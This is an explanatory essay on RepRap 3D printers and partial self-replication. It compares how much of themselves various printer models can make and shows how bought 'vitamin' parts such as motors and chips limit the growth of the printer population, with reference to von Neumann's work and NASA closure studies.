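# RepRap and partial self-replication: how much of itself a machine can make, and what the missing parts mean for growth

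## What is the closure problem, and which part of it did RepRap take on?

RepRap is an open-source 3D printer that can print many of the parts for another printer like itself. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, began the project in the mid-2000s and gave the designs away so that anyone with a working machine could print a set of parts for a friend. The name is short for "replicating rapid prototyper", after an older term for 3D printing, "rapid prototyping". People still have to buy the motors, electronics and metal rods, and assemble the new machine.

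Engineers call it assisted self-replication when a machine does some of the steps needed to copy itself and people or other machines do the rest. Autotrophic replication means copying from raw materials with no outside help. Nobody had built a machine that could do this when Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) wrote up the project's results in *RepRap*. Such a machine would need closure, the ability to produce everything required to make a copy of itself. RepRap has partial closure, meaning that some of its inputs must come from outside.

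### Von Neumann's stockroom

The mathematician John von Neumann gave the first serious account of a self-copying machine, in lectures that began in 1948. He imagined a physical device adrift in a "sea" of loose spare parts. Freitas and Merkle (2004) describe its cycle in their survey of the field, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. A memory tape specifies the next part. The machine catches whatever part floats by, tests it, and either throws it back or, if it is the right kind, joins it to the piece it already holds. When the body of the copy is complete, the machine duplicates its own tape onto the copy's blank one and switches the copy on. It uses the tape twice, first as instructions to follow and then as data to copy. This answers an old objection that a self-copying machine would need a description of itself, which would have to contain a description of that description, and so on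 without end.

A self-replicating machine might need as few as eight kinds of part: four that handle signals, plus a girder, a "muscle", a welding organ and a cutting organ. It could still contain hundreds of thousands or millions of parts in total.

Von Neumann's scheme doesn't specify an energy source. He put that off, perhaps meaning to add a battery to the list of parts later, and died in 1957 without finishing the design. The scheme also assumes a supply of fairly advanced parts. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death, he warns that anyone who picks parts that are too large has "killed the problem", because the parts already do the things that need explaining. He conceded that even with sensible parts, the approach had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half. He was thinking of how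 molecules come to form such parts in nature, but an engineer faces the same gap, because someone has to make parts such as the muscle.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, describes a row of industrial robots that are complete except for one fuse each. The first robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour. There are now two working robots, so in a sense the first has reproduced. At the other extreme would be a machine that could copy itself from a hot gas of mixed atoms. Real replicators, including people, fall somewhere in between. The report roughly estimates that it would take about 10²⁸ bits to describe 100 kg of randomly chosen atoms, while human chromosomes hold about 10¹⁰, and the highly ordered environment on Earth supplies the rest. Needing supplied parts is therefore not a flaw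 in itself, but a claim that a machine copies itself means little unless we know what parts and materials it was given.

### Assembling a copy and making its parts

To copy itself, a machine must make the parts (self-manufacture) and put them together (self-assembly). Most self-copying hardware built before RepRap only assembled supplied parts.

In the late 1950s Lionel and Roger Penrose cut wooden blocks with interlocking profiles and put them on a surface that shook from side to side. If a linked "seed" was already on the surface, loose blocks joined into copies of it. In 2003 Suthakorn and colleagues built a robot, partly out of LEGO, that assembled a copy of itself from a set of ready-made subsystems with the help of three assembly stations. The robot took 135 seconds, under human supervision. In 2005 Zykov and colleagues used cubes with electromagnets on their faces. Each cube was cut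 along a diagonal so that its two halves could swivel. A stack of four cubes bent over, picked up new cubes and built a second stack in about two and a half minutes, while people refilled the two feeding points.

Those times are so short because the clock starts after the parts have been made. The 135 seconds leave out all the work of making motors and controllers, so they don't show how fast such robots could multiply. Bowyer (2006), in *The Self-replicating Rapid Prototyper*, a conference address introducing RepRap, observed that machines of this kind need a supply of intricate building blocks. He didn't count this as cheating, since living things need amino acids too. But each cube is a quarter of the robot, while an amino acid is a very small and simple part of a cell, so the comparison makes the robots seem more self-sufficient than they are.

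Sells (2009), in *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, a doctoral thesis on the first RepRap, concluded from a deliberately crude calculation that modular self-assembly is practical only when the modules are extremely small. A living cell contains about 6 × 10¹⁴ amino acids. If each were replaced with a 40 mm plastic block, like those another researcher had used for a self-assembling machine, the cell would become a cube 7.3 km on a side. A useful machine on the human scale needs parts shaped for their jobs, so something has to make many different shapes.

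### Three kinds of closure

The NASA team had to address the manufacturing half because it was planning for the Moon, where every missing part would have to come from Earth by rocket. It proposed a factory that would grow from a 100-ton "seed" and produce its own weight in machinery each year. To find out whether such a factory could work, Freitas and Gilbreath imagine taking it apart. If the factory cannot make every piece, it cannot fully replicate.

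Full closure has three requirements. Matter closure means that the system can carry out every physical step of its own construction, from digging ore to final assembly. Energy closure means that it can supply enough power, in the right form. Information closure means that it can control the whole process. A system can have some of these without the others. For example, a lunar factory might make all its own parts and power but still lack information closure because operators steered it from Earth. A fully closed factory still takes in sunlight and ore from its surroundings, but it collects them itself.

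Passing a yes-or-no test on each part is not enough either. The team put three questions to every design:

- Can the system make every part?
- Can it make enough of each?
- Can it make them fast enough?

For a factory with one slow lathe, the answer might be yes to the first question and no to the last. The team asked all three about eleven functions, among them assembling machines, shaping parts, extracting materials, mining, transport, inspection, repair, computing and power. Wherever the answer was no, the designer added machines or, if the problem was speed, allowed more time or changed the design. The designer then asked the questions again, because the factory also had to make the parts for any new machines. A factory that gained a machine for grinding bearings, for example, would also have to make that machine, including its motor and abrasive wheels. After closing all the gaps, the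 designer was to go through the design once more and remove surplus capacity. The team found the procedure cumbersome.

Whether the loop ever ends depends on r, the average number of new parts, not yet on the list, needed to make each part. A factory with N parts needs rN more to make them, and those need r²N more, for a total of N(1 + r + r² + …). If r is 1 or more, the list grows for ever. If r is below 1, it settles at N/(1 − r), so 1,000 parts become 2,000 when r is 0.5 and 10,000 when r is 0.9. There is good reason to think r can fall below 1, because one lathe can make many kinds of shaft. The factories of the United States, with people running them, can produce more factories, so closure is possible for something the size of a national economy. The NASA team did not know how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

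### Vitamins

The report suggested that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95% closure and ship the remainder from Earth. The team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of machinery it built. A factory designed around 18 chemical elements would need 45 kg to supply everything, while one using the mix of 84 elements that American industry consumes would need 2,984 kg. In both cases, between 2 and 14 kg was enough to supply more than 90% of the mass. These figures cover only the supply of elements, and making a ball bearing takes much more than having the right iron and chromium, so if anything they understate how hard the last tenth is.

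The report calls the shipped items "vitamin parts", a phrase it treats as already in use, and mentions earlier studies of space manufacturing that had put them at 4 to 10% of the total. A vitamin is a part that a self-copying machine needs but cannot make. Freitas and Merkle compare such machines to humans, who can reproduce but have to take in vitamin C, which most other vertebrates make for themselves. Typical vitamins are light and hard to manufacture, such as bearings, precision instruments and above all microchips. Freitas and Merkle quote George Friedman's explanation that it takes many tons of equipment to make a few ounces of chips, so a machine that made its own would have to include a chip factory and copy it in every generation.

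### One machine or a whole workshop

There are two ways to organise self-manufacture. In unit growth, a collection of different machines together reproduces the collection. In unit replication, one device makes all its own parts. (The NASA report used the terms a little differently. Its "unit" was an entire factory, which either built a second factory or enlarged itself.)

Unit growth is close to ordinary industry. Von Neumann noticed that a well-equipped machine shop can make the tools in it, and Sells points to the machine-tool maker Yamazaki Mazak, whose automated production lines make parts for the machines in those lines. The drawback is bulk. Bowyer describes the same loop as the NASA team, in which better workshop equipment makes any one item easier to make but also increases the number of items to make.

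Unit replication avoids this problem if a single process is versatile enough to make most of the shapes a machine needs. A lathe cuts round parts and a milling machine cuts flat ones, and neither could make more than a fraction of itself. Jones and colleagues give this as one possible reason why nobody had achieved unit replication. RepRap aimed to achieve it, and the first model could make 48% of its own parts by count, excluding fasteners.

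### Bowyer's bargain

Most designers of self-copying machines had aimed for as much independence as possible. Bowyer thought this was the wrong target for a machine on Earth, because almost every organism here depends on other species. Only a few microbes can live on minerals alone. He considered machines that would prey on something, scavenge its waste, or enter into mutualism, an arrangement from which both sides gain. He chose mutualism, with people as the partner.

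Machines make objects accurately and without tiring, but they are bad at manipulations that a small child finds easy. People are good at handling parts but less accurate, and they get tired. So the printer would make a kit of parts and a person would assemble it. Jones and colleagues compare the person to the bee that pollinates red clover. The bee gets nectar for its help, and the person gets household goods, which the printer can make when it isn't printing parts for another printer. The designs are free to copy, under a licence that requires anyone who distributes an improved version to share the improvements.

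In the NASA study's terms, RepRap deliberately gives up most of closure. It draws power from a socket and is controlled by a computer, so it has neither energy nor information closure. Within matter closure, it addresses making parts but not assembling them. Earlier demonstrations had concentrated on assembly and skipped making parts. Even RepRap's part-making is not fully closed, because it starts from bought plastic filament.

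Jones and colleagues liken the arrangement between RepRap and its users, like that between flowers and bees, to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither party can do better by changing course alone. But people will keep their side only as long as the printed goods are worth the hours of assembly, and a cheap factory-built printer would change that calculation. RepRap also depends on the companies that make its motors and chips, which are paid in money rather than printed goods and would carry on without it. Bowyer classed their products with the amino acids, as things the surroundings provide. That seems reasonable for a machine on Earth, but it means that RepRap, like von Neumann's machine, still needs a stock of ready-made parts, which now come from shops.

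### Why melted plastic

Bowyer picked filament printing. Software cuts a digital model of the part into thin horizontal slices. A motor pushes a plastic filament, 3 mm thick in the early machines, into a heated chamber, and the melted plastic comes out of a nozzle about half a millimetre wide. The nozzle moves over a flat bed, tracing the outline of the lowest slice and filling it in. The plastic hardens, the gap between nozzle and bed widens by one layer, and the nozzle prints the next slice on top.

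Bowyer chose filament printing mostly by elimination. He ruled out machining because cutting metal takes large forces, and machine tools resist those forces with massive cast bases that a small machine could hardly make for itself. Planning a cutting tool's path around a complicated shape is also much harder for a computer than stacking slices. He ruled out laser-based printing because lasers are expensive and a printer was unlikely to be able to print one. That left gluing and cutting sheets of paper, which was attractively simple, and filament printing, which could in principle work with several materials and so might one day make a larger share of its own parts. His team also guessed, correctly, that they could build a filament printer with garden-shed methods.

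RepRap rejected inkjet heads even though they are cheap and easy to find. The machine was unlikely to be able to make them, since they need microfabrication. There was also a commercial problem, because manufacturers sell printers at a discount, recover the money on the heads, and sometimes fit chips that prevent refilling. If the machine depended on a vitamin controlled by a few companies, those companies could decide how freely it spread.

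This is why the team required every part the printer could not make to be cheap and widely available. Jones and colleagues argued that the easier the parts are to get, the more likely someone is to build the copy. Bowyer saw no point in printing screws and electric motors when anyone could buy them, and he set a target of €300 for the materials of a whole machine. Apart from the motors and electronics, nearly all the parts the first production model could not print were available from an ordinary hardware shop. The machine ran on 12 volts, so it could use the power supply from an old PC.

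## How much of itself can a RepRap make, and why not the rest?

### The first copy

A commercial 3D printer made the plastic parts for the parent machine, a Darwin, the project's first production model. The parent then printed a complete set of those parts for a child machine in about 100 hours, using a plant-based plastic called PLA. Vik Olliver, a volunteer from New Zealand, spent about 20 hours assembling them with bought motors, electronics, rods, belts and fasteners. The child finished printing its first part on 29 May 2008 at the University of Bath. Sells, who designed the machine's mechanics, put the total cost at about £300.

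The child machine did not work at first because its builders had cut one of the drive belts too long, according to *RepRap's Birthday* (2016), an anniversary note from Bowyer's company, RepRap Ltd. The machine printed perfectly if somebody held a screwdriver against the belt, so the builders designed a belt tensioner, held the screwdriver in place while the child printed the part, and then fitted it. The part took about 20 minutes.

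Accounts differ on where this happened. The Engineer's *Machine copies itself* reports that Olliver printed and assembled the parts in Auckland, and Sells also places the demonstration in New Zealand. RepRap Ltd says Olliver, Sells and Bowyer assembled the machine on 29 May. Science 2.0's *RepRap Open Source Machine Prints 3-D Objects Including Copies of Itself* and Jones and colleagues both report that the child made its first part in Bath. Most likely, Olliver printed the parts and built most of the child in Auckland, and the three men got it running in Bath. A photograph shows parent and child side by side, but not where the parent was when it printed the parts.

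### Why errors need not build up

Copies of copies tend to get worse. In *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, a mathematical study of self-copying robots, Chirikjian (2022) gives the example of a mould that produces a casting, which is then used to make the next mould. Each round adds random flaws. Chirikjian expects such errors to degrade almost any artificial replicator over the generations, whatever correction its designers build in.

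RepRap has some protection against errors building up over generations, because the shape of each part comes from a computer file, which does not wear, rather than from the parent's own copy of the part. If every machine still printed parts 1% longer than its own, the parts would be about 10% too long after ten generations. In practice, the builder checks the parts with callipers and turns the adjusting screws on the new machine until it prints accurately, as machinists do with ordinary machine tools, so the error starts again from near zero.

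Some of a RepRap's accuracy comes from its bought parts. Olliver told Petch in *Interview Vik Olliver first RepRap volunteer didn't just build 3D printer* that the project had to "cheat" by using factory-made precision rods and belts.

Jones and colleagues conclude that RepRap copying does not degenerate, meaning that a copy stays within set tolerances and works as well as the original. The child met that standard. One child and one belt tensioner are weak evidence about many generations, but the reasoning holds as long as someone supplies good callipers. They accept that the callipers come from outside, and suggest that a printer might instead calibrate itself using light interference, but call this "a heroic effort to overcome a simple externality".

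### How much depends on the measure

Sells counted the parts of a Darwin with one extruder, the unit that melts the plastic and pushes it out. Nuts, bolts, washers and other fasteners made up 73% of the parts. Darwin could print 48% of the remaining 27%, or 13% of all its parts.

Sells thought that the fasteners distorted the result. Each joint needed at least two bolts, each with a nut and two washers, so it added at least eight bought pieces to the count. Most of the joints were there to let researchers swap modules, and a finished product could use glue instead. Jones and colleagues agreed that a glued machine would be simpler and cheaper, though harder to repair. The 13% figure still applies to the machine that Olliver built.

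The count is also generous because Sells treated each electronic assembly as one part, so a circuit board with all its components counts the same as a plastic bracket.

Printed parts make up a smaller share of the machine by weight than by count. The second model, Mendel, also printed 48% of its parts by count, or 57% if the owner replaced its ball bearings with plain ones. The project's specification page, *Mendel*, lists 1,110 mL of printed parts in a 7 kg machine. If those parts were solid PLA, with an assumed density of 1.24 g/mL, they would weigh 1.38 kg, or 20% of the machine. But printed parts are usually slightly hollow. At the standard settings, 15 mL of plastic makes 19 mL of finished object, so the parts would weigh 1.09 kg, or 16% of the machine.

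The same calculation for Darwin, a 14 kg machine with 1,200 mL of printed parts, gives 8 to 11%. The printed share by mass almost doubled from Darwin to Mendel, while the share by count stayed the same, because Mendel needed far less bought material. The share by cost is lower still. At the PLA price listed on the Mendel page, €22 per kilogram, the printed parts cost €24 to €30 in a machine whose materials cost €400.

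| Machine | Measure | Share it makes itself |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin | Count, with fasteners | 13% |
| Darwin | Count, without fasteners | 48% |
| Darwin | Mass (estimate) | 8–11% |
| Mendel | Count, without fasteners | 48%, or 57% with plain bearings |
| Mendel | Mass (estimate) | 16–20% |
| Mendel | Cost of materials (estimate) | 6–8% |
| "Latest RepRap" on the project's website | Count, without nuts and bolts | 70% |
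| Snappy | Volume | 73% |

The 70% figure comes from RepRap's *About*, which does not name the model. Snappy is a 2015 design by Revar Desmera, a member of the RepRap community. Its parts snap together without screws, and plastic racks and gears replace the belts. Apart from the motors and electronics, its unprinted parts are little more than a glass plate and one bearing. Its 73% is by volume, and the share by mass must be lower because steel is about six times as dense as plastic.

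Parts that make up most of a printer can account for only a small share of its cost. Tom's Hardware's *Open-source 3D printer uses $30 of classic LEGO bricks* describes a printer that doesn't copy itself but is 92% Lego bricks. The bricks account for only $30 of its $180 cost, and the other 13 parts cost $150.

None of these measures accounts for how complicated the bought parts are. Chirikjian suggests dividing the complexity of the whole system by that of its most complicated input. This ratio might be in the millions for a bacterium, which assembles itself from small molecules, and in the tens or hundreds for the self-copying robots built so far. The numbers would depend on how engineers measured complexity, for example by counting pieces or manufacturing steps. But a printer that takes in a finished microprocessor would score badly on almost any measure, however many brackets it printed.

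### What the printer cannot make

Sells went through Darwin's bought parts and asked why the machine could not print each one. For some there was no real obstacle. The designers had bought springs, cable ties and a fibreboard bed for convenience.

Fasteners and rods are harder to print. A bolt needs more strength and accuracy than Darwin's plastic could provide. Printed struts might hold the frame together in place of the rods, but some rods also act as rails, and Darwin could not print a surface accurate enough for that. The designer of a later self-copying project, described in RepRap's *MultiRep*, printed threaded rods that seemed stable at 100 or 200 mm but looked likely to bend too much at the length the machine needed.

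Printers can now largely make their own bearings and belts. Darwin already slid on plastic bearings and used ball bearings only in the extruder's gearbox. It could not print belts because it had no flexible plastic, and the teeth on the belt pulleys were slightly too fine for it to print. In *Can You 3D Print a 3D Printer?*, Douglas and Bertasius (2024) describe a more recent machine, the Mulbot, with printed belts and partly printed bearings. They also warn that such machines lose stiffness, which lowers print quality. Snappy's plastic parts wear, so it needs frequent maintenance.

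A printer that works only in PLA or ABS, the plastic used in Lego bricks, cannot make its own hot nozzle, because the nozzle has to stay solid at the temperature that melts the plastic, 190 °C for PLA and 240 °C for ABS. Darwin's nozzle was brass, and its hole was about the smallest that a builder can drill easily. A sleeve of PTFE, the non-stick coating on frying pans, sat behind the nozzle and kept the heat away from the printed parts. Sells listed the possible solution as "Unknown" for only one item, the heating wire.

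Wiring needs a material that conducts well, and a motor also needs magnets and a core. Chips need conductors too, but at a far smaller scale. The finest details Jones and colleagues had printed were gear teeth of about 1.5 mm, while the features on a processor from 1971 measured about 0.01 mm.

Industrial metal printers can now make most of the metal parts, including nozzles and bearings, but Douglas and Bertasius find the cost almost impossible to justify. Using one also wouldn't give RepRap closure, because someone would still have to make the metal printer.

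### From 48% to 94%, and the last 2%

Sells expected about a year of redesign to raise the share of itself that the machine could make from 48% to 67%, with much the same printing process. Glue would replace the fasteners. The machine would print its own springs, cable clips, bed and fan blades and, with slightly finer printing, its pulleys and gears too.

Getting to 94% would take about two more years and three new tool heads. The most important head would print resin that sets hard, which could make rods, threads, bearing surfaces and the parts near the heater. Another would print flexible plastic for belts, and the third would lay down metal alloy for circuit boards. The printer still couldn't make its electronic components, motors, cables, solenoids or heating wire. These are only 6% of the parts by count, but they include nearly everything needed to drive, heat and control the printer.

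Sells's forecast, which assumed that volunteers would concentrate on the task, implied that RepRap would reach 94% in about 2012. Snappy reached 73% by volume in 2015. Its designer achieved this by reworking mechanical parts in plastic, without the new materials. In 2018 Olliver told Petch that the average user's feedstock had hardly changed since he made the first PLA filament.

Desmera told Atlas Obscura, an online magazine, that printers would reach 100% self-manufacture within a couple of decades. Bowyer expected great improvements but thought going from 98% to 100% would be "virtually impossible". Sells also acknowledged that complete self-manufacture might be an impossible ideal.

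### Tons of equipment, ounces of chips

Friedman's point about chip-making equipment supports Bowyer's doubt. Freitas and Merkle estimate that this equipment weighs about 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it. Friedman accepted that partial closure could save a great deal. If a lunar factory made 96% of its own mass, rockets would have to carry only a twenty-fifth as much. But a 7 kg printer would have to become a plant weighing tons to make its own controller chip.

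Freitas and Merkle reply that this need not be true at the molecular scale. Their example is a robot arm that Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, designed for building things out of atoms or molecules. The arm would have about 4 million atoms in 50 parts, so it would weigh about 50 times as much as an average part. If it placed a million atoms a second, it could process its own weight in four seconds. By contrast, they estimate that a machine that makes one computer chip a minute would need 24 days to produce its own weight.

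The figure of 24 days is too low, because it holds only if a chip weighs about an ounce. At one gram per chip, a one-ton machine would need nearly two years, which makes the contrast sharper. The weak point in the comparison is the arm, which was only a design on paper. Its ratio of 50 also leaves out the equipment needed to feed and control it. The argument shows that chips need not be an obstacle for every replicator, but it doesn't remove the obstacle for a machine that prints in plastic.

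### Printed circuits, motors and chips

Sells had already printed a simple circuit. The print head put molten Wood's metal, an alloy that melts at 70 °C, into channels 2 mm wide in a plastic part. The project planned to print complete circuit boards next and eventually transistors. But in 2018 Olliver said it was "still tough to print a circuit, let alone a functioning electronic component". By the end of 2024 hobbyists could print the connections on a board in conductive filament, according to Douglas and Bertasius, but they still had to attach bought components.

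Motors have advanced more recently. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) printed solenoids, coils that work as electromagnets. MIT News reported that the solenoids could take twice as much current as other printed devices and produce a magnetic field three times as large.

In February 2026 MIT announced a complete printed motor. *Fully 3D-Printed Electric Motor Manufactured via Multi-Modal, Multi Material Extrusion* reports that the printer made all the critical components, and that the only step left was magnetising the magnets. Printing took about three hours and the materials cost about 50 cents, according to MIT EECS's *3D-printing platform rapidly produces complex electric machines*.

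This is a real advance on one of the hardest vitamins, since Sells had expected printed motors only in the far future. But it is a linear motor, which moves back and forth, while a RepRap uses motors that rotate in small, exact steps. The MIT group lists a fully printed rotary motor as future work. The group's printer also handles conducting and magnetic materials, which an ordinary RepRap does not.

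Chips remain the furthest from being printable. Douglas and Bertasius judged that practical printed chips were decades off, though they mentioned university researchers in Austin, Texas, who had printed transistors about as small as those on chips from the early 1970s.

Olliver has taken on the problem of size with a printer called RepRapMicron. A very sharp needle dips into ultraviolet-setting nail gel and leaves tiny dots on a glass slide. The goal is to print details of about 10 micrometres (0.01 mm), the feature size of Intel's 4004 processor (Hackaday, *The Latest from RepRapMicron*, 2026). So far the dots are 20 to 40 micrometres across, according to the project's page on the RepRap wiki, although Olliver chose that size so that people could handle the results. The layers are 1 to 3 micrometres thick, and the machine cannot reliably stack more than about 30 of them. In September 2026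 it printed a model boat 0.65 mm long in 13 hours (Stevenson, *This Tiny 0.650mm #3DBenchy Took 13 Hours to Print*, 2026).

Olliver hopes that the machine will one day print a smaller working version of itself, which could then print an even smaller one. For now it uses bought motors and a bought controller board. At 10 micrometres it would match the resolution of an early chip, but it still couldn't print a transistor from nail gel, because a transistor needs semiconducting material and nail gel is an insulator. Olliver has discussed printing memory cells in a gel that conducts ions.

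### Power, plastic and instructions

A running Darwin draws about 60 W and generates none of it. At that rate, printing the parts for a copy uses about 6 kWh. The machine can run from a car battery where there is no mains supply. A solar panel could keep the battery charged, but the panel would be one more vitamin. The 6 kWh excludes the energy used to make the steel, motors and chips.

The plastic also comes from outside the machine. Before suitable filament was on sale, Olliver and his colleagues made their own by rolling softened plastic between sheets of glass, with a knitting needle as a spacer, and joining the pieces with a cigarette lighter. Jones and colleagues imagined owners growing a starch crop and turning it into PLA. The difficult step is drying the lactic acid to less than one part water in 10 million, which they did by heating it and passing dry nitrogen over it for half an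 hour. An owner who did the same would no longer need to buy filament, but would need a farm and a small chemical works, which a RepRap can't print.

Darwin and Mendel both relied on a separate computer to slice the digital models and send instructions. According to the MultiRep page, the Gada Prize, a contest for self-copying printers, required an entry to print 90% of its components by volume, produce a full set within ten days, use no more than 60 W and work without a PC attached. Many later printers can run a finished set of instructions without a PC, because their control software sits on a chip inside the machine. Someone still has to buy that chip and load the software onto it, whereas von Neumann's imagined machine did the equivalent of that loading itself when it copied its tape.

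## How fast did RepRaps multiply, and how do missing parts limit growth?

### Days to print, months to double

At its normal settings, a Mendel prints 19 mL of finished part an hour, so its 1,110 mL of printed parts should take about 58 hours. Printing takes longer in practice. Chris Palmer, a RepRap developer in Manchester, logged the printing of a Darwin's 109 plastic parts, and his log appears in Open Source Ecology's *HydraRaptor's Second Child*. His software calculated 74 hours, but the job took about 100 because many parts needed a throwaway base layer and the printer had to heat up and cool down between prints. Eight of his 117 prints failed. If a Mendel lost time in the same proportion, a set of parts would take closer to 78 hours. Sells put Darwin's full cycle, including assembly, at a week.

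Jones and colleagues count four RepRaps at the start of 2008, all with parts from commercial printers, and estimate about 4,500 machines two and a half years later. That is about ten doublings, or one every three months. Sales of electronics kits set a lower limit of 3,000 machines, which barely changes the doubling time. This growth was far slower than weekly doubling, which would have turned four machines into more than one for every person on Earth in 31 weeks.

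The pace was far from steady, though. The history page on RepRap's website gives a series of earlier counts, which it labels as guesses:

| Date | Machines | Doubling time since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| Christmas 2007 | 8 | – |
| May 2008 | 100 | 1.4 months |
| Summer 2009 | 400 | 7 months |
| Summer 2010 | 1,500 | 6 months |
| Spring 2011 | 4,000 | 6 months |

These counts are hard to reconcile with the others. The figure for summer 2010 is a third of Jones and colleagues' estimate, and Sells thought there were already more than 1,000 Darwins in January 2009. But growth from Sells's 1,000 to Jones and colleagues' 4,500 means a doubling time of about eight months, and de Bruijn's *The Viability of Open Design*, which included a survey of 386 RepRap users, gives six months. Despite their different totals, all of these sources are consistent with a very fast start followed by a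 doubling every six to eight months.

The fast start had little to do with self-copying. No RepRap had printed a full set of parts for another until May 2008, and by then, according to the history page, there were already 100 machines. Their builders had cut the parts from wood or acrylic, or bought moulded ones. Many of these machines were RepStraps, which are printers built without RepRap-printed parts that can print the first parts for a RepRap. Jones and colleagues could not tell how many of the 4,500 machines were RepStraps. In January 2009 Sells wrote that geometric growth through replication "has yet to happen". The three-month doubling time therefore measures how fast people were building cheap printers by any method.

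### Where the time went

Fifty-eight hours is less than 3% of three months, so a printer twice as fast would have shortened the doubling time by about a day.

Human work took up most of the remaining time. Josef Průša, a Czech student who later founded one of the largest companies to come out of the project, tried to build a Mendel and found it very complex. Finding the parts and assembling them "took far too long", he said in Raspberry Pi's *Meet Josef Průša*. Failed prints added hours or days, not months.

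Demand mattered too. Few people need a second printer, so an owner who prints copies has to find other people who want them. The first known buyers of a RepRap-printed set, two men in Toronto, traded a case of beer for it. By spring 2011, Palmer alone had made more than 100 RepRaps for other people. One person printing set after set adds machines at a steady rate. Growth is exponential only if the new owners also print sets and keep finding people who want them.

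### The limit set by bought parts

Even with plenty of willing builders, the vitamins would still limit growth. Let T be the time a machine needs to make its share of one copy. A population of N machines can make N/T copies per unit of time. If each machine has mass m and makes a fraction c of that mass, every copy needs (1 − c)m of vitamins, so the population uses them at a rate of N(1 − c)m/T.

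Now let outside suppliers deliver a fixed amount V per unit of time. While there are few machines, the supply is more than enough and the population grows exponentially. The machines need the whole supply when

N = VT/((1 − c)m).

After that, vitamins arrive for only V/((1 − c)m) copies per unit of time, however many machines are standing ready. Growth becomes linear.

For example, suppose a copy takes a week and suppliers can provide vitamins for 1,000 printers a week. One printer becomes about 1,000 in ten weeks. The next three doublings take about one, two and four weeks. After a year there are about 43,000 printers, whereas weekly doubling would have produced 4.5 quadrillion. If printers wear out after five years, the population eventually stops growing at about 260,000, because every delivery goes into replacements.

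If a machine makes a fraction c of itself, the same supply of outside parts is enough for 1/(1 − c) times as many copies as it would be for a machine that makes none of its parts. This allows log₂(1/(1 − c)) extra doublings.

| Share made internally | Copies from the same supply | Extra doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 48% | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.3 |
| 94% | 17 | 4.1 |
| 96% | 25 | 4.6 |
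| 99.9% | 1,000 | 10 |

Raising the share of itself that a machine can make from 48% to 94% gains about three doublings. Going from 94% to 99.9% gains almost six more, which is more than all the earlier increases combined.

If the supply of motors and chips grows, the printer population ends up growing at the same rate. If their output doubles every three years, the number of printers will settle into doubling every three years too, whether they make 48% or 96% of themselves. A printer that makes 96% of itself has a lead of 4.6 doublings, or about 14 years of growth, over one that makes nothing, but it gets that lead only once. To keep the population doubling on a fixed supply, designers would have to halve the share of vitamins, the parts a printer can't make, every time the population doubled.

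Making more parts also takes longer. A Mendel extrudes about 19 g of PLA an hour. If it could print its whole 7 kg at that speed, the job would take 16 days instead of two or three. Higher closure therefore raises the limit on growth but slows growth towards that limit, unless the machine also gets faster.

### Measuring closure in whatever is scarce

The formula uses mass, which makes sense if mass limits the supply, as it does for a rocket. On Earth the limit is more likely to be money or one particular component. If a machine makes 99% of its mass but needs one bought controller, and only 10,000 controllers are available each month, the population cannot grow by more than 10,000 machines a month, even if every other part is free. When a machine needs several vitamins, the limit is the smallest number obtained by dividing each vitamin's monthly supply by the amount one copy needs.

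An average can therefore be very misleading. Sells's plan to raise the self-made share of parts from 48% to 94% by count would cut the bought share from 52% to 6%, but that 6% includes the motors and chips. If motors are scarce, the plan would not allow any more machines, rather than the nearly nine times as many one might expect from the percentages, because each machine would need as many motors as before.

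People's time was scarcer than motors. A few thousand RepRaps could not exhaust the world's motor supply, but people had to do all the assembly. At 20 hours per machine, building 1,000 printers a week would keep 500 people busy full time. Printing a larger share of the parts would do little to reduce that.

### When every missing kilogram needs a rocket

On the Moon, mass really is scarce. Freitas and Merkle note that the studies that put vitamins at 4 to 10% of a space factory's needs were for factories making other products, such as solar cells. A factory that copied itself would also have to make its own mining and processing machines. Even if NASA's 100-ton factory reached 96% closure, its first copy would still need 4 tons from Earth. If the factories doubled every year, there would be 1,024 of them after ten years, and copying them all the following year would take 4,096 tons of vitamins,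 or more than 10,000 tons at 90% closure.

A NASA-led group tried to avoid this by letting closure rise as the industry grew. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) models an industry that starts with 7.7 tons of diggers, chemical plants, 3D printers and robots, which people operate from Earth. This equipment is too limited to copy itself, so it builds cruder, heavier machines out of poor alloys, and each later generation improves on the one before. At first all the electronics come from Earth. The third generation makes 90% of its own, the fourth 95%, the fifth 99% and the sixth 100%.

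In the fastest version, rockets land 41 tons in total and the industry ends up with 40,000 tons of equipment. That is almost 1,000 times the mass landed, about what a constant closure of 99.9% would allow. A slower version lands 12 tons and ends up with 156 tons. Every kilogram landed near a lunar pole requires about 4 kg in low Earth orbit, so at $10,000 per kilogram, putting enough into orbit to land 12 tons would cost about $0.5 billion. That excludes the cost of the onward journey, developing the technology and paying the operators.

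Metzger and colleagues also ran the model with the chips always coming from Earth. The launch mass then grew exponentially with the industry, and they expect the chips alone would become too expensive to launch within a few decades. Launch mass also depended on assembly time. When the robots took three times as long to put machines together, the total roughly doubled, to 83 tons, because the early robots also had to come from Earth.

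The model is good evidence that a small imported share can become a huge burden, but much weaker evidence that the Moon could do without imports, because Metzger and colleagues put the rise from 90% to 100% into the model as a target. They call their assessment "very rough".

They also stress that speed depends on a machine's mass divided by its rate of output. They calculate that a 300 kg printer making 0.1 kg an hour for 70% of the time would produce its own weight in about three months, but those figures give nearly six. They consider printing at that rate too slow, and suggest that the printers make moulds so that the robots can cast large numbers of identical parts much faster.

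### Factories take over

Companies had turned to moulds before RepRap had copied itself. Around Christmas 2007, the Bath team gave a commercially printed set of Darwin parts to Ian Adkins of the British firm Bits from Bytes, who made silicone moulds from them and began selling moulded copies. Sells explained why this would be profitable. Making things locally works best when people want many different products from a few materials, but a central factory is faster when a great many people want the same product, such as a set of printer parts.

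Průša's designs moved the same way. His i3 printer replaced the threaded-rod frame with a metal plate, which a RepRap could not print. Hackaday reported in 2014 that the change was controversial because it reduced self-replication, but that buyers did not mind. The i3 and similar designs were the third most popular type on 3D Hubs, an online printing service.

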